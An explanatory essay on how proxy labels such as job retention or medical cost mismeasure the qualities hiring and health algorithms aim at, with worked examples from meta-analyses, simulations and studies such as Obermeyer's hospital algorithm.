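Nobody can directly calculate how much of the ultimate criterion retention captures, because no record of that criterion exists. Thorndike's substitute was to correlate the intermediate criteria with one another. If two of them agree, each gains some support, but if they disagree, at least one may be a poor measure, or they may capture different parts of the job.

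Many studies have compared turnover with job performance, and several teams have pooled the results. In the figures below, a negative correlation means that better performers tend to leave less often.

| Meta-analysis | Studies and people | Departures counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvoy and Cascio, 1987 | 24 studies, 7,717 people | All | −0.28 |
| The same | Not given separately | Voluntary | −0.24 |
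| Bycio, Hackett and Alvares, 1990 | Not given | Voluntary | −0.17 |
| Williams and Livingstone, 1994 | 55 studies, 15,138 people | Voluntary | −0.16 |

The overall figure comes from McEvoy and Cascio (1987), *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave*, and the size of the largest sample comes from Williams and Livingstone (1994), *Another Look at The Relationship Between Performance and Voluntary Turnover*. Trevor and colleagues list the correlations for voluntary departures. McEvoy and Cascio's correlation is a little stronger when all departures are included, as one would expect if employers mostly dismiss people whose work is poor.

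These relationships are weak. In the petroleum company, the correlation of −0.20 corresponds to people who quit being rated, on average, about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale than everyone else. A label that picked out stayers would favour better workers only slightly.

Quitting is also a poor guide to attendance. Berry and colleagues found that it was only weakly linked to absence and hardly at all to lateness.

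SIOP warns that a supervisor's liking for a worker, and whether the two share an ethnic background, can affect performance ratings. Bingham and Freyd considered ratings the least dependable criterion. Some of the weakness in these correlations could therefore come from the ratings, and the true correlation may be higher than 0.2, though that doesn't make retention a good measure of dependability.

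A straight-line correlation can also miss a curved relationship between performance and turnover. Jackofsky proposed that poor performers leave because employers push them out and excellent ones leave because they have better offers, so average performers stay longest. Williams and Livingstone found support for this U-shape, though Trevor and colleagues note that the evidence came from eight results in four studies. They also cite two small studies that found no curve. One, of 142 nurses, found no relationship at all, and the other, of 93 human services supervisors, found that better performers were more likely to quit.

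Trevor and colleagues did find the curve in their own, much larger sample. Among people with similar pay growth and promotions, those at the bottom of the rating scale quit at nearly five times the rate of those whose ratings averaged 3, and those at the top quit at more than five times the middle group's rate. But the top group had only 23 people, and the 363 people in the two groups just below it quit at about the same rate as the middle group.

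Part of the curve could come from averaging. Supervisors gave ratings once a year, so someone who left after a single top rating had a perfect average, while someone who stayed five years needed top marks nearly every time to come close. That would put early leavers at both ends of the scale even if performance had no effect on quitting. However, top performers with fast-growing pay quit no more than average ones, which is some evidence of a real effect. Temple University's *Any port in a storm*, a summary of research by In-Sue Oh and colleagues, reports that the extra departures at both extremes occur mainly among less emotionally stable employees.

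If the curve is real, the call centre's label is most often wrong about some of its best agents. Even if it isn't, the straight-line correlation is too weak to treat staying as a sign of good work in an individual case.

### How long to wait

The builders must also decide when to check who is still on the payroll. The longer they wait, the more undependable agents will have been dismissed, but the more agents will also have left for outside reasons. Suppose a centre hires 1,000 agents, of whom 700 are dependable. Each month, 2 percent of the remaining agents leave for outside reasons. For the first six months, the centre also dismisses 10 percent of the remaining undependable agents each month. Then the dismissals stop, because the undependable agents who are left have learned how much their managers will tolerate.

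| Label set after | Leavers | Share of leavers who are dependable | Stayers | Share of stayers who are undependable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49 | 28% | 951 | 28% |
| 6 months | 239 | 33% | 761 | 19% |
| 12 months | 326 | 46% | 674 | 19% |
| 24 months | 471 | 57% | 529 | 19% |

The people still employed after one month are, as a group, barely more dependable than everyone the centre hired. The group's dependability stops rising by six months. About four in five of the people who leave after that are dependable, and by 24 months dependable people make up the majority of all leavers. Of the four cutoffs in this example, six months is the best, and twelve months is clearly worse.

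The answer depends on the invented pattern of dismissals. If managers needed a year of warnings before they could dismiss anyone, a six-month label would miss most of the people it was meant to identify. The assumption that poor matches leave early has some support. Bingham and Freyd observed that in some occupations so many unsuited workers leave in the first weeks that those who remain are too similar in ability for useful experiments.

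The length of time a retention label covers affects what it measures as well as its accuracy. A 30-day label, like the one behind the inventory's scale for early quitting, mostly captures whether people turned up for training and found the job roughly as advertised. A six-month label captures whether they learned the work and, at a business like Xerox's, whether they stayed long enough to repay the cost of their training. A two-year label can also reflect raises, promotions, house moves and babies. Its practical drawback is that it can only come from people hired at least two years ago, perhaps in a different job market.

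The meta-analyses disagree about whether the time span and unemployment affect the link between performance and quitting. McEvoy and Cascio found some sign that both did, but Williams and Livingstone, with more than twice as many studies, found that neither did. Their result concerns only the strength of that link. A recession could still change how many people stay, which remains a problem for a centre that trains on one year's hires and scores the next year's.

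### Three hard cases

An agent might never miss a shift, give a month's notice after ten months to take a better-paid job, and write up every open complaint for whoever takes over. The label would still be 0. On any ordinary understanding of "dependable" this is a mistake, and the cause is contamination, since the better offer came from outside. An employer could fairly say that the agent had let the company down by leaving within a year if the agent had promised at the interview to stay for two. Without such a promise, the agent owed the centre good work and proper notice, and gave both.

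The next agent is careless, loses callers' details and is often late, but stays because no other employer in town is hiring, so the label is 1. Both faults affect this label, which omits the agent's carelessness and reflects the lack of other jobs. If the centre dismissed careless agents promptly, some of the carelessness would show up as zeros and the label would be less deficient. A centre desperate for staff may keep almost anyone, and its retention record will then be an especially poor guide to who is reliable.

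The third agent works a three-month contract every winter to cover the Christmas rush. Over four winters, this agent has completed every contract and missed no shifts. With one row per hire, the training file records four zeros for this agent. Scovill's rule doesn't help unless "layoff" is stretched to include a contract that ended on the agreed date. The builders could leave out temporary staff, or record whether each person completed the period they had agreed to work, which would change the agent's four zeros to four ones. That label can't be applied in the same way to permanent staff, because they haven't agreed to an end date. The nearest equivalent for them is whether they worked their notice.

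## How errors in the label become errors about people

Wrong labels harm new applicants, who are scored by a model trained on thousands of such labels. The agents the labels describe are not harmed, because they have already stayed or left. How badly the model misjudges applicants depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but much more on whether the errors follow a pattern in the features.

### Errors that fall at random

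Take a group of applicants who all give the same answers, and suppose that a share *q* of people who answer this way are dependable. Some dependable people leave within the year, and the label misses them; call their share *m*. Some undependable people stay and get a 1 they haven't earned; call their share *w*. The share of the whole group with a 1 is then

(1 − *m*) × *q* + *w* × (1 − *q*) = *w* + (1 − *m* − *w*) × *q*.

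Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive a general version of this formula, in which *m* and *w* may differ from person to person. If neither varies, the formula gives a straight line, which slopes upwards as long as *m* and *w* add up to less than 1. A group with a larger share of dependable people then also has a larger share of stayers.

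Suppose 30 percent of dependable agents leave and 40 percent of undependable ones stay. If half of all agents are dependable, a label that treats staying as dependability is wrong about 35 percent of agents. In a group that is 70 percent dependable, 61 percent will stay, compared with 55 percent in a group that is 50 percent dependable. The label still ranks the two groups correctly, but it shows a difference of 6 points when the real difference in dependability is 20.

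Random error in the label can hide a small difference between groups when there are few records. With 100 past agents in each of these two groups, chance alone would put them in the wrong order in the payroll file about one time in five. If the file recorded dependability itself, that would happen less than one time in 500. With 1,000 agents in each group, the wrong order would appear in the payroll file only about one time in 300. More data can therefore make up for random error, and a large employer may have plenty.

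Labels can also be wrong more often for some people than for others. Suppose an applicant has a 90 percent chance of being dependable but belongs to a group whose labels are wrong 30 percent of the time, for dependable and undependable people alike. A model trained on those labels will estimate the applicant's chance at 66 percent. A second applicant has a 75 percent chance, but labels for that applicant's group are wrong only 5 percent of the time, so the model will estimate 72.5 percent and rank the second applicant above the first, who is more likely to be dependable.

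Both figures are still above one half, and Menon and colleagues prove that this always happens when the error rate is the same in both directions and below 50 percent. An employer who hired everyone with a better than even chance would therefore make the same decisions as with perfect labels, but one who takes the 300 highest scores out of 1,000 has no such guarantee. Menon and colleagues also show that the whole ranking stays the same if, roughly, errors are most common in borderline cases. That condition might hold for photographs labelled by tired annotators, but it doesn't hold for bus journeys, which affect borderline and excellent agents alike.

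### Errors that follow a feature

Linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up weighted features, shows exactly where such errors go. Let *D* be an agent's dependability, *L* the label, and *E* the error in the label, so that *L* = *D* + *E*. Let *x* be one feature, say distance from home to work. The regression weight for *x* is its covariance with the outcome (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of *x*. Because the label is a sum, its covariance with *x* is a sum as well:

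Cov(*x*, *L*) / Var(*x*) = Cov(*x*, *D*) / Var(*x*) + Cov(*x*, *E*) / Var(*x*).

The first term on the right is the weight the builders want. If the error is unrelated to distance, the second term is zero and the model learns that weight on average. Otherwise, the weight it learns also includes the full second term.

Suppose the centre measures dependability from 0 to 100 and converts length of stay to the same scale. Distance has nothing to do with dependability, but each extra kilometre lowers the label by half a point. The model will therefore give distance a weight of −0.5 instead of the correct 0, so an applicant who lives 20 kilometres further away loses 10 points.

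With several features, the label can go wrong in two ways. It may respond weakly to dependability, which shrinks all the correct weights by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. It may also respond directly to a feature, which adds a term to that feature's weight and can change the ranking. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) give the general formula in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. They also prove that when the added term isn't zero, the model's errors in predicting the construct correlate with the features, so it repeatedly misjudges the same kinds of people.

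Mikhaeil and colleagues give an example from medicine in which the construct, diabetes, can be measured well, unlike reliability in a call centre. An American health survey asked people whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes and also measured their blood sugar. According to research that Mikhaeil and colleagues cite, 16 percent of diabetics with health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 29 percent of diabetics without it. If 14 percent of people in both groups had diabetes, doctors would have diagnosed 11.8 percent of the insured and 9.9 percent of the uninsured. A model trained on diagnoses, with insurance as a feature, would predict less diabetes among uninsured people, even though the true rates were equal.

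Mikhaeil and colleagues trained models on the diagnoses and compared the predictions with the blood tests. The models underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status made the predictions worse for the uninsured. Measured against the blood tests, overall accuracy was 85.8 percent with or without insurance status, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

### What a high score is worth

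An employer might accept a distorted ranking if the people at the top were still much better than average. A formula from personnel psychology gives the size of the advantage. Suppose applicants' scores and their dependability together follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each has a bell curve and the two are linked by a correlation *r*. Measure both in standard deviations from the applicants' average. An applicant with score *s* then has an expected dependability of *r* × *s*. Averaging over everyone hired gives

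average dependability of those hired = *r* × *i*,

where *i* is their average score. If the employer hires from the top down, *i* depends only on the share of applicants hired. It equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by that share. For the top 10 percent, the height is 0.1755, so *i* is 1.755. Animal breeders call *i* the selection intensity, and Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity* lists its values. With *r* = 0.3:

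| Share hired | Average score (*i*) | Average dependability (0.3 × *i*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 1.159 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.87 |

Raising the score cutoff brings in more dependable people, but it also widens the gap between their scores and their actual dependability, because dependability rises only three tenths as much as the score. In the top 10 percent by score, the average score would be higher than that of 96 percent of applicants, while the average dependability would be higher than that of only 70 percent.

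If a score correlates with dependability at 0.3 and otherwise reflects one unrelated influence, such as convenient circumstances, it must correlate with that influence at 0.95, the square root of 1 − 0.3². The top 1 percent of scorers are then on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean in dependability and 2.54 above it in convenience. An employer who hires only these people is selecting mostly for convenient circumstances, such as living close to work.

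*Utility Analysis*, by Cabrera and Raju, reviews how psychologists since the 1940s have converted the result of this formula into money. They multiply *r* × *i* by the value to the employer of one standard deviation of performance, then subtract the cost of testing. A cautious rule of thumb for that value is 40 percent of salary, or £8,000 for an agent paid £20,000. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and, in its usual form, normally distributed scores and top-down hiring. It overstates the gain when the best applicants turn the job down.

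To estimate what a hiring score is worth, an employer needs to know how it correlates with the value of people's work. Employers seldom know this, so, as Cabrera and Raju explain, they usually substitute the score's correlation with performance ratings. A call centre might use its correlation with retention instead. Suppose the score correlates at 0.5 with retention, retention correlates at 0.3 with dependability, and nothing else connects the score with dependability. The score's correlation with dependability is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the centre hires the top-scoring 30 percent of applicants and values dependability at £8,000 per standard deviation, each hire is worth about £1,400 a year more than a randomly chosen one, before testing costs. Using 0.5 by mistake would give about £4,600.

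The condition that nothing else connects them is important. The *r* in the formula is the correlation between the score and dependability, and it can differ greatly between two models trained on the same label.

### Short and long commutes

Suppose 400 people apply to the call centre for 200 places. Half of them have a short commute and half a long one, and half of each group are dependable. A test shows perfectly who is dependable, which no real test does, but it means that any mistake below must come from the label. The chance of staying twelve months depends on both dependability and the commute:

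| Applicants | Number | Chance of staying | Expected stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute, dependable | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Short commute, not dependable | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Long commute, dependable | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Long commute, not dependable | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

In these figures, everyone starts with a 0.2 chance of staying, dependability adds 0.3, and a short commute adds 0.4. With enough past records, a model that has both features will learn this rule exactly. It will then rank the applicants in the order of the table and fill the 200 places with everyone who has a short commute. Of these, 150 (75 percent) will stay, but only 100 (50 percent) are dependable, the same share that random selection would give.

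Without commute data, the model can learn only that 70 percent of dependable people stay and 40 percent of the others do, because each group has an even mix of commutes. It therefore selects all 200 dependable applicants. The share of hires who stay falls from 75 to 70 percent, while the share who are dependable rises from 50 to 100 percent.

The model that uses the commute would score higher on a test set. If each model predicts "stay" for anyone with at least an even chance of staying, the one with the commute is correct for 70 percent of applicants and the one without it for 65 percent. The builders would keep the commute as an input and report an improvement.

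Both models were trained on the same label. In this pool, retention and dependability correlate at about 0.30, slightly above the strongest correlation between retention and performance in the meta-analyses. With that correlation, hiring could be perfect or no better than a lottery, so an employer can't use the correlation alone to predict which to expect.

Even with the commute included, the scores correlate with dependability at 0.6, because dependable people rank first within each commute group. But a short commute adds more to the score than dependability does, so undependable people who live nearby outrank dependable people who don't. If a short commute added only 0.2, this would not happen, and the model would select all the dependable applicants despite its flawed label. Few real cases are so clear-cut. If the test gave graded scores, even a small bonus for living nearby would move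 some people past others.

The effect of including the commute also depends on the number of places. With 100 places, both models select only dependable people. The model that includes the commute selects only those who live nearby, and 90 percent of them stay, compared with 70 percent of those selected by the other model. With 300 places, two thirds of the hires are dependable under either model. Between 100 and 300 places, including the commute lowers the share of hires who are dependable, and the drop is largest at 200.

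Evolv left distance out because of concerns about race. In a pool like this one, that choice would also have doubled the number of dependable hires.

### More features, worse predictions

Adding a feature to a model generally improves its predictions of the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that, when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can also worsen predictions of the quality the label is meant to measure. Many builders run this risk because they give a model every feature they have and expect the fitting procedure to ignore the useless ones.

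Their theorem takes a simple form when the builders add one feature with a straight-line effect. Let *c* be the weight the feature gets in predicting the label, and *t* the weight it would deserve in predicting the construct, in both cases with the other features already in the model. Let *V* be how much the feature varies among people who are alike on those other features. Adding it changes the average squared error about the construct by

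*V* × *c* × (*c* − 2*t*).

A positive result means the predictions get worse. The result is always positive if *t* is zero or has the opposite sign to *c*, which is the case that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues single out. The formula also implies that the feature helps only if its true weight has the same sign as its weight in the model and is more than half as large. In the commute example, *V* is 0.25, *c* is 0.4 and *t* is 0, so the squared error should rise by 0.04. If a dependable person counts as 1 and an undependable one as 0, the error rises from 0.125 to 0.165, as the formula predicts.

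In a more serious example, American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. The builders of these scores want to predict crime but train them on later arrests or convictions, and an arrest depends on where the police are as well as on what a person does. One study that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite found that the concentration of police in parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people were speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for speeding.

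Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood doesn't affect behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Past behaviour tends to continue, so that person is also less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise that person's risk score when it should lower it.

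In the simulation in Zanger-Tishler's paper, the links from policing to arrests, from behaviour to arrests and from past to future behaviour all have a strength of 0.4. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the formulas in the paper's supplement give it a weight of about +0.37 for predicting arrests and −0.08 for predicting behaviour. Even if crime really is more common in heavily policed areas, adding the neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests reduces the squared error in predicting behaviour only if its weight for predicting behaviour is more than half its weight for predicting arrests. In this simulation, that requires a correlation of about 0.38 between neighbourhood and behaviour.

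A call centre can make the same mistake with job history. Suppose two applicants each stayed two years in their last job, but one lived across the road from it and the other took two buses to get there. The second applicant's record is better evidence of dependability because it was harder to achieve. But if that applicant would also need two buses to reach the call centre, a retention model will probably give them the lower score.

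Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then studied 25,918 real cases of people arrested for a felony in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. A second also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody has a record of who committed another crime, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They gave each person a probability of reoffending that depended on age, past arrests and district, with a number, ρ, representing the effect of the district.

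In the researchers' equation, ρ represents how a heavily policed district affects the chance of reoffending. If ρ is 0, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of reoffending. In a heavily policed district, that chance falls to 31 percent if ρ is −0.5 and rises to 55 percent if ρ is +0.5. The researchers varied ρ and checked how well each model ranked people who reoffended above people who didn't. The smaller model ranked them better when ρ was negative, and the larger one did when ρ was sufficiently positive.

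This experiment can't show whether the district belongs in a risk score for that county, since the answer depends on a number the researchers chose. It does show that 25,918 cases of real arrest data fit either answer. Anyone who includes the district is making an assumption about crime that the arrest data cannot check. (With health costs as the label, where the data did include a measure of need, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a model with 128 features identified more high-need patients than one with 150.)

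### Features that reveal whose labels are wrong

A model can add a label's error to one group's scores only if its features help identify that group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets common in fairness research. They divided the people in each dataset into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They then changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data, for example by recording women with high incomes as having low incomes, but left the test data unchanged.

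They then measured how often each model recognised people who really had the favourable outcome, and compared the rates between groups. A gap of 0.08 means that the rate was 8 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. They also trained a separate model to predict group membership from the features, to test how much the features revealed about it. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance, and 1 is perfect.

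| Dataset and groups | How well features reveal the group | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

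Changing a fifth of the favourable labels was enough to produce a clear gap in datasets whose features revealed a person's group, but even changing all of them made no statistically significant difference in datasets whose features revealed little about it. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the features are responsible. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features from the Adult data one at a time, the same changes to the labels produced smaller gaps.

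Errors can remain even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment data, the model became worse at recognising employed people in both groups as the researchers changed more labels. It could not distinguish people with wrong labels from the rest, so the errors spread to everyone. This is fairer between the groups but may be no more accurate.

The results also suggest that collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, a popular remedy, works poorly when the new records have the same faulty label. With the original labels, removing the group from the training data made little difference to the gap in most datasets. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were changed, the gap was smaller without the group than with it in six of eight comparisons. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show that leaving people out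 is a good idea.

The researchers introduced the errors in these experiments artificially and treated the original labels as correct, although the reoffending data have all the problems of arrest records. Real errors are also messier than a fixed share of labels changed at random within a group. In a call centre, the closest comparison is agents who live far from work and whose labels are wrongly recorded as zero instead of one more often than other agents' labels. A model could then identify these agents from their home address, car ownership or even preferred shift.

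### When extra features still help

Zanger-Tishler proves that if the label's error is independent of all the features, then with enough data, adding features can't increase the squared error in predicting the construct and will often reduce it. A clerk's typing mistakes are a fair example of independent error, as is a fire that closes one office, provided the people who worked there resembled everyone else.

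A feature can also help when the label's error depends on it, as long as it contains enough information about dependability itself. Suppose that, among applicants with the same test result, those with call-centre experience are 10 percentage points more likely to stay. Including experience improves predictions of dependability if those applicants are also more than 5 points more likely to be dependable. The builders can calculate the difference in staying from the payroll file, but they have to estimate the difference in dependability from other evidence or from what they know about the work.

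Leaving a feature out also has risks. Other features may reveal it, as a postcode reveals a commute. If the feature is related to the construct, the model may also shift its influence onto the remaining features. For example, if 90 percent of the dependable applicants in the pool of 400 had long commutes and 90 percent of the others had short ones, a model that included the commute would again select everyone who lives nearby, and 10 percent of them would be dependable. Without the commute, the model would learn that 54 percent of dependable people stay and 56 percent of the others do. It would therefore rank every undependable applicant above every dependable one and select nobody dependable.

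The average squared error about dependability nevertheless falls in this pool, from 0.277 to 0.263, as the theorem requires. Squared error measures how far the scores are from the truth across all applicants, while hiring depends only on who is above the cut-off. A builder who removes a feature therefore needs to check who gets hired as well as the average error.

Builders can also keep a misleading feature and use it to estimate the error in the label, as Mikhaeil and colleagues did with insurance status. But builders need to know from another source how the error arises.

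## Who is judged favourably when the target changes

The best field evidence on the choice of label comes from health care, because hospitals keep separate records of what their patients cost and how ill they are. A researcher can train a model on one and check the results against the other. Employers can seldom make the same check for dependability.

### Predicting cost to find need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a team of nurses and extra doctor's appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest.

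The algorithm was meant to measure need for care, and its label was a patient's total medical costs over a year. It predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past spending. Its makers left race out. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

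At one large academic hospital, the researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted its label, cost, about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have closed that gap.

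Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two kinds of explanation in earlier research. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic, get time off work or arrange child care. These problems affect Black patients more to the extent that they are poorer. Black patients may also trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

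A count of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy label, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If illnesses go undiagnosed more often in Black patients, as diabetes does in uninsured people, the true gap in illness was wider than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8.

### Three labels, three groups of patients

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They compared white patients just above the automatic threshold with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient whenever that patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

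A new label wouldn't necessarily produce that result. The swaps were based on the illnesses patients actually had, which a model can only predict, and they never moved a sick white patient up from below the threshold. To test the effect of a new label, the researchers trained three models of their own that used the same features, again without race, and differed only in the label. The table describes the top 3 percent of patients under each model, in data held back for testing.

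| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is a reasonable choice. A hospital might predict total costs because the programme exists partly to save money. It might prefer to predict avoidable costs, those of emergency visits and hospital stays, because the programme works mainly by preventing crises. Or it could count chronic illnesses, since the nurses spend their time managing them.

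Every model did best on its own label but fairly well on the other two. The largest difference was in total costs: switching from the cost label to the illness label reduced the top group's share of them from 16.5 to 12.1 percent. A hospital that cared mainly about its budget would therefore become less able to identify high-cost patients by switching. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled.

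Doctors had the final say for most patients but did little to change the pattern. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9 percent. A recruiter who reviews applicants with a "reliability score" on the screen may also do little to correct it.

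The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758, although the features and the training procedure stayed the same.

### Why ordinary checks miss the problem

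Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. Bias in face recognition is easier to detect. Some systems make more mistakes with women and Black people, and a tester can discover this by counting errors for each group, because every photograph has a known right answer.

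In the hospital, the same check would have compared predicted costs with actual costs, and the algorithm would have passed. It would also have passed a check for race among its features. Comparing how often it selected each group would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the data but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. An auditor might have concluded that it favoured Black patients, although they were so much sicker than white patients that even this rate was too low.

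The researchers saw the bias only when they compared the scores with a separate record of illness. Any hospital with such a record could have made this simple check. A call centre that has only a payroll file can't make the equivalent check, because it has nothing to compare retention with.

### Counting the people whose result depends on the label

The hospital experiment shows how the make-up of the selected group changes, but not how many individuals gain or lose a place. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to count these individuals. "Multiplicity" means that several models are about equally good but treat some people differently. Earlier research had looked for it among models that predict the same label, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues extended the idea to models that predict different labels, each of which a reasonable person might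 choose.

Their method assumes that the decision-maker has a fixed number of places, κ (kappa), and gives them to the people with the highest scores. It allows each label to count on its own or in combination with others. One model predicts each label, the builders put the predictions on a common scale, and a person's final score is a weighted average:

score = α₁ × (prediction for label 1) + α₂ × (prediction for label 2) + …

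The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. Giving one label all the weight is the same as using that label alone. A tool for allocating housing in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, works similarly. It adds up three predictions about a homeless person: whether they will need inpatient mental health care, go to jail, and visit an emergency room at least four times.

The top-κ ambiguity is the share of people who get a place under some choice of weights but not under another. Suppose five people apply for two jobs at the call centre, which has one model that predicts retention and another that predicts attendance, each with scores out of 100:

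| Applicant | Retention score | Attendance score | Hired on retention | Hired on attendance | Hired on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 88 | 48 | Yes | No | No |
| R | 66 | 86 | No | Yes | No |
| S | 78 | 78 | No | No | Yes |
| T | 50 | 64 | No | No | No |

P gets a job whatever the weights and T never does. The results for Q, R and S depend on the weights, so the ambiguity is 60 percent. S comes third on both labels and would be rejected if the centre used either alone, but gets a job if retention has between 40 and 75 percent of the weight.

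Watson-Daniels and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the weights that give each person the best possible rank and those that give the worst, because trying out a few weights would miss some of these changes. If the best rank is within the top κ and the worst is outside it, that person's result can change with the weights. They also prove that some people cannot reach the top κ under any weights, so the program can skip them.

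They applied the method to the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in partly synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. With total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as the labels, the result could flip for nearly 5 percent of patients. When they used one label at a time and compared all the linear models that predicted it nearly as well as the best one, the result could flip for only about 1 to 2 percent. By the paper's definitions, the first figure is a share of all patients and the second a share of those the best model selected, so they aren't directly comparable. Putting them on the same basis would probably make the choice of label look even more important.

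Five percent can also be a lot of people compared with the number of places available. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the results for 500 would depend on the weights, while a programme for the top 3 percent would have only 300 places.

Some people, like applicant P, are selected under every choice of weights. When the programme took the top 10 percent of patients, this was true of more than half of those it selected. Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard such decisions as less arbitrary and suggest that a low share of them is a reason to think harder about the label, or about whether to use a model at all. This test is sensible, but it can't detect a fault that all the labels share. An unreliable bus lowers both attendance and retention, so a dependable applicant who relies on it might be rejected however the two are weighted.

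The method can also find the weights that give a particular group the most or the fewest places. In the hospital data, Black patients got the most places with 95 percent of the weight on chronic illnesses and 5 percent on total costs. An employer who wanted to exclude certain people could use the method to choose among labels that all look respectable.

### A simulated employer

There is less evidence about different labels in hiring, because outsiders can rarely retrain an employer's model. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) offers an online simulator instead. It uses real people's results on eleven cognitive tests, grouped into memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The user moves five sliders to set how much each trait matters in a good employee, then moves them again to create a second definition.

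For each definition, the simulator calculates everyone's weighted score, picks 100 people at random from the top 15 percent as the "good" employees, and trains a model to recognise people like them. It then breaks down the two models' selections by gender, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often stark. In one example, the median score of American candidates was about 0.57 under one definition and 0.63 under the other.

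The simulator is a teaching tool, and it can't show how much the choice of label matters to real employers. Its users invent the targets, and nobody in the data did the job. The labels are also calculated from the same tests that the models learn from, so each model largely recovers the preferences its user entered. If men and women differ on memory and reasoning tests, moving weight from one test to the other will change who ranks highest.

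To use the simulator in practice, an employer could replace the sliders with its own staff records. Gala and colleagues suggest sales, years to promotion and length of tenure as measures, and recommend trying several combinations.

### Who does well when the label is retention

Evolv, which supplied Xerox's hiring tool, directly measured one influence on retention, the distance between home and workplace. A model that used this distance would have given higher scores to people who lived near the office. Evolv left distance out because, given residential segregation, those scores could have favoured whichever racial group lived nearby.

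The group that would have gained depends on where the office is. A call centre would favour white applicants if it were in a mostly white suburb, and Black applicants if it were in a mostly Black part of the city. An employer could reverse the effect by moving, without any change in how dependable the applicants are.

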